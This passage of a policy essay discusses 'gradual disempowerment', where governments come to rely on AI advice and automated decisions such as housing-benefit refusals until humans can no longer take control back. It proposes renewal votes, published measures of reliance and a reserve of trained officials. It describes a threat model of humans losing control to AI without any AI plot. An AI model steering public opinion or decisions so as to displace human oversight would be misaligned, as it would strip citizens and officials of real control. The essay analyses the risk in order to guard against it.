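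Elections could continue while governments came to rely on AI systems. Politicians would still pass the laws, but they might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Competition would push every government towards this reliance, because a country that kept humans in charge of its economy or defence could fall behind one that didn't. Each step would be sensible on its own, and none would require a plot by the AI systems.

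Sorota's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* describes how an algorithm's recommendation can become the default in an office and then the rule. Officials who could overrule it seldom do, partly because the institution discourages it and partly because they have forgotten how. Sorota fears that people who let machines decide small things will struggle to take back control when far more is at stake.

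Sorota draws a parallel with the Soviet Union, where many citizens had lost the habit of political debate by the time Mikhail Gorbachev invited them to take part in the 1980s. The example is less discouraging than Sorota suggests, because people can recover political habits quickly when they see a reason to. Soviet citizens voted in contested elections in 1989, and two years later crowds in Moscow helped to defeat a coup.

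Nobody has yet observed the later stages of the process that Kulveit and colleagues theorize. The cases from England, Australia and the Netherlands do not refute the theory, because all three governments still depended on human taxpayers and staff, and human judges could stop them. The theory is much stronger for whole economies than for a single benefit such as housing benefit, because automating that benefit gives a country no military advantage and tenants can still compare the system with the officials they remember.

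A renewal vote is the best available response to gradual change, because it gives the public an occasion to decide that would not otherwise arise. For the vote to offer a real choice, the ministry would have to publish measures of how much has changed since the last one, such as the share of claims that officials decide themselves, how often they overrule the AI, and how long they would need to clear a month's claims without it. Kulveit and colleagues propose similar measures for society as a whole, including how many major company decisions AI makes and how complex legislation has become.

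They are less confident about votes themselves. They want democratic processes to become faster and more representative, but doubt that direct democracy would serve people better in the long run. If AI systems come to shape what people read and believe, a state that follows public opinion more closely will also be more influenced by those systems. This is a reason to keep courts and an independent control body alongside the votes, but not to leave the decision to politicians, who would read the same material and take advice from the same systems.

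### Keeping humans able to do the work

A vote to bring back officials cannot be carried out if the officials have gone. Johnson and colleagues report that public agencies scrambled to train human assessors when courts ruled against algorithms that decided how much home care disabled Americans would receive. Bogiatzis-Gibbons describes an American state that withdrew a faulty fraud-detection system but never recovered the social-work skills the system had displaced.

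Johnson and colleagues recommend that organisations plan and budget for a return to work without the algorithm. For housing benefit, the simplest plan is to have officials decide a random share of claims without seeing the AI's answer. This would keep them in practice and give new staff real cases to learn from. Comparing their decisions with the AI's would also show how often the AI and experienced humans disagree, and reviewing those cases would produce the error figures the public needs to notice a problem.

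How much work officials could take back from the AI depends on how many officials the ministry keeps. Suppose there are 100,000 claims a month, the AI refuses 10,000 of them, and officials normally decide 5,000. If voters wanted officials to decide every claim, the ministry would need 20 times its usual capacity, which it could not find in a few weeks. Taking over only the refusals would require twice the usual capacity. Overtime and recently retired staff might cover that, although refusals take longer than easy approvals. A ballot paper could offer both options, with a realistic date for when officials could take over under each.

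This reserve costs money every month and seems useless until something goes wrong, so a finance minister looking for savings will be tempted to cut it. The benefit law could make such a cut self-defeating by taking away the AI's power to refuse anybody if officials decided less than the required 5 per cent of claims for three months in a row. The AI would regain that power only when the ministry had hired enough people to meet the requirement again.
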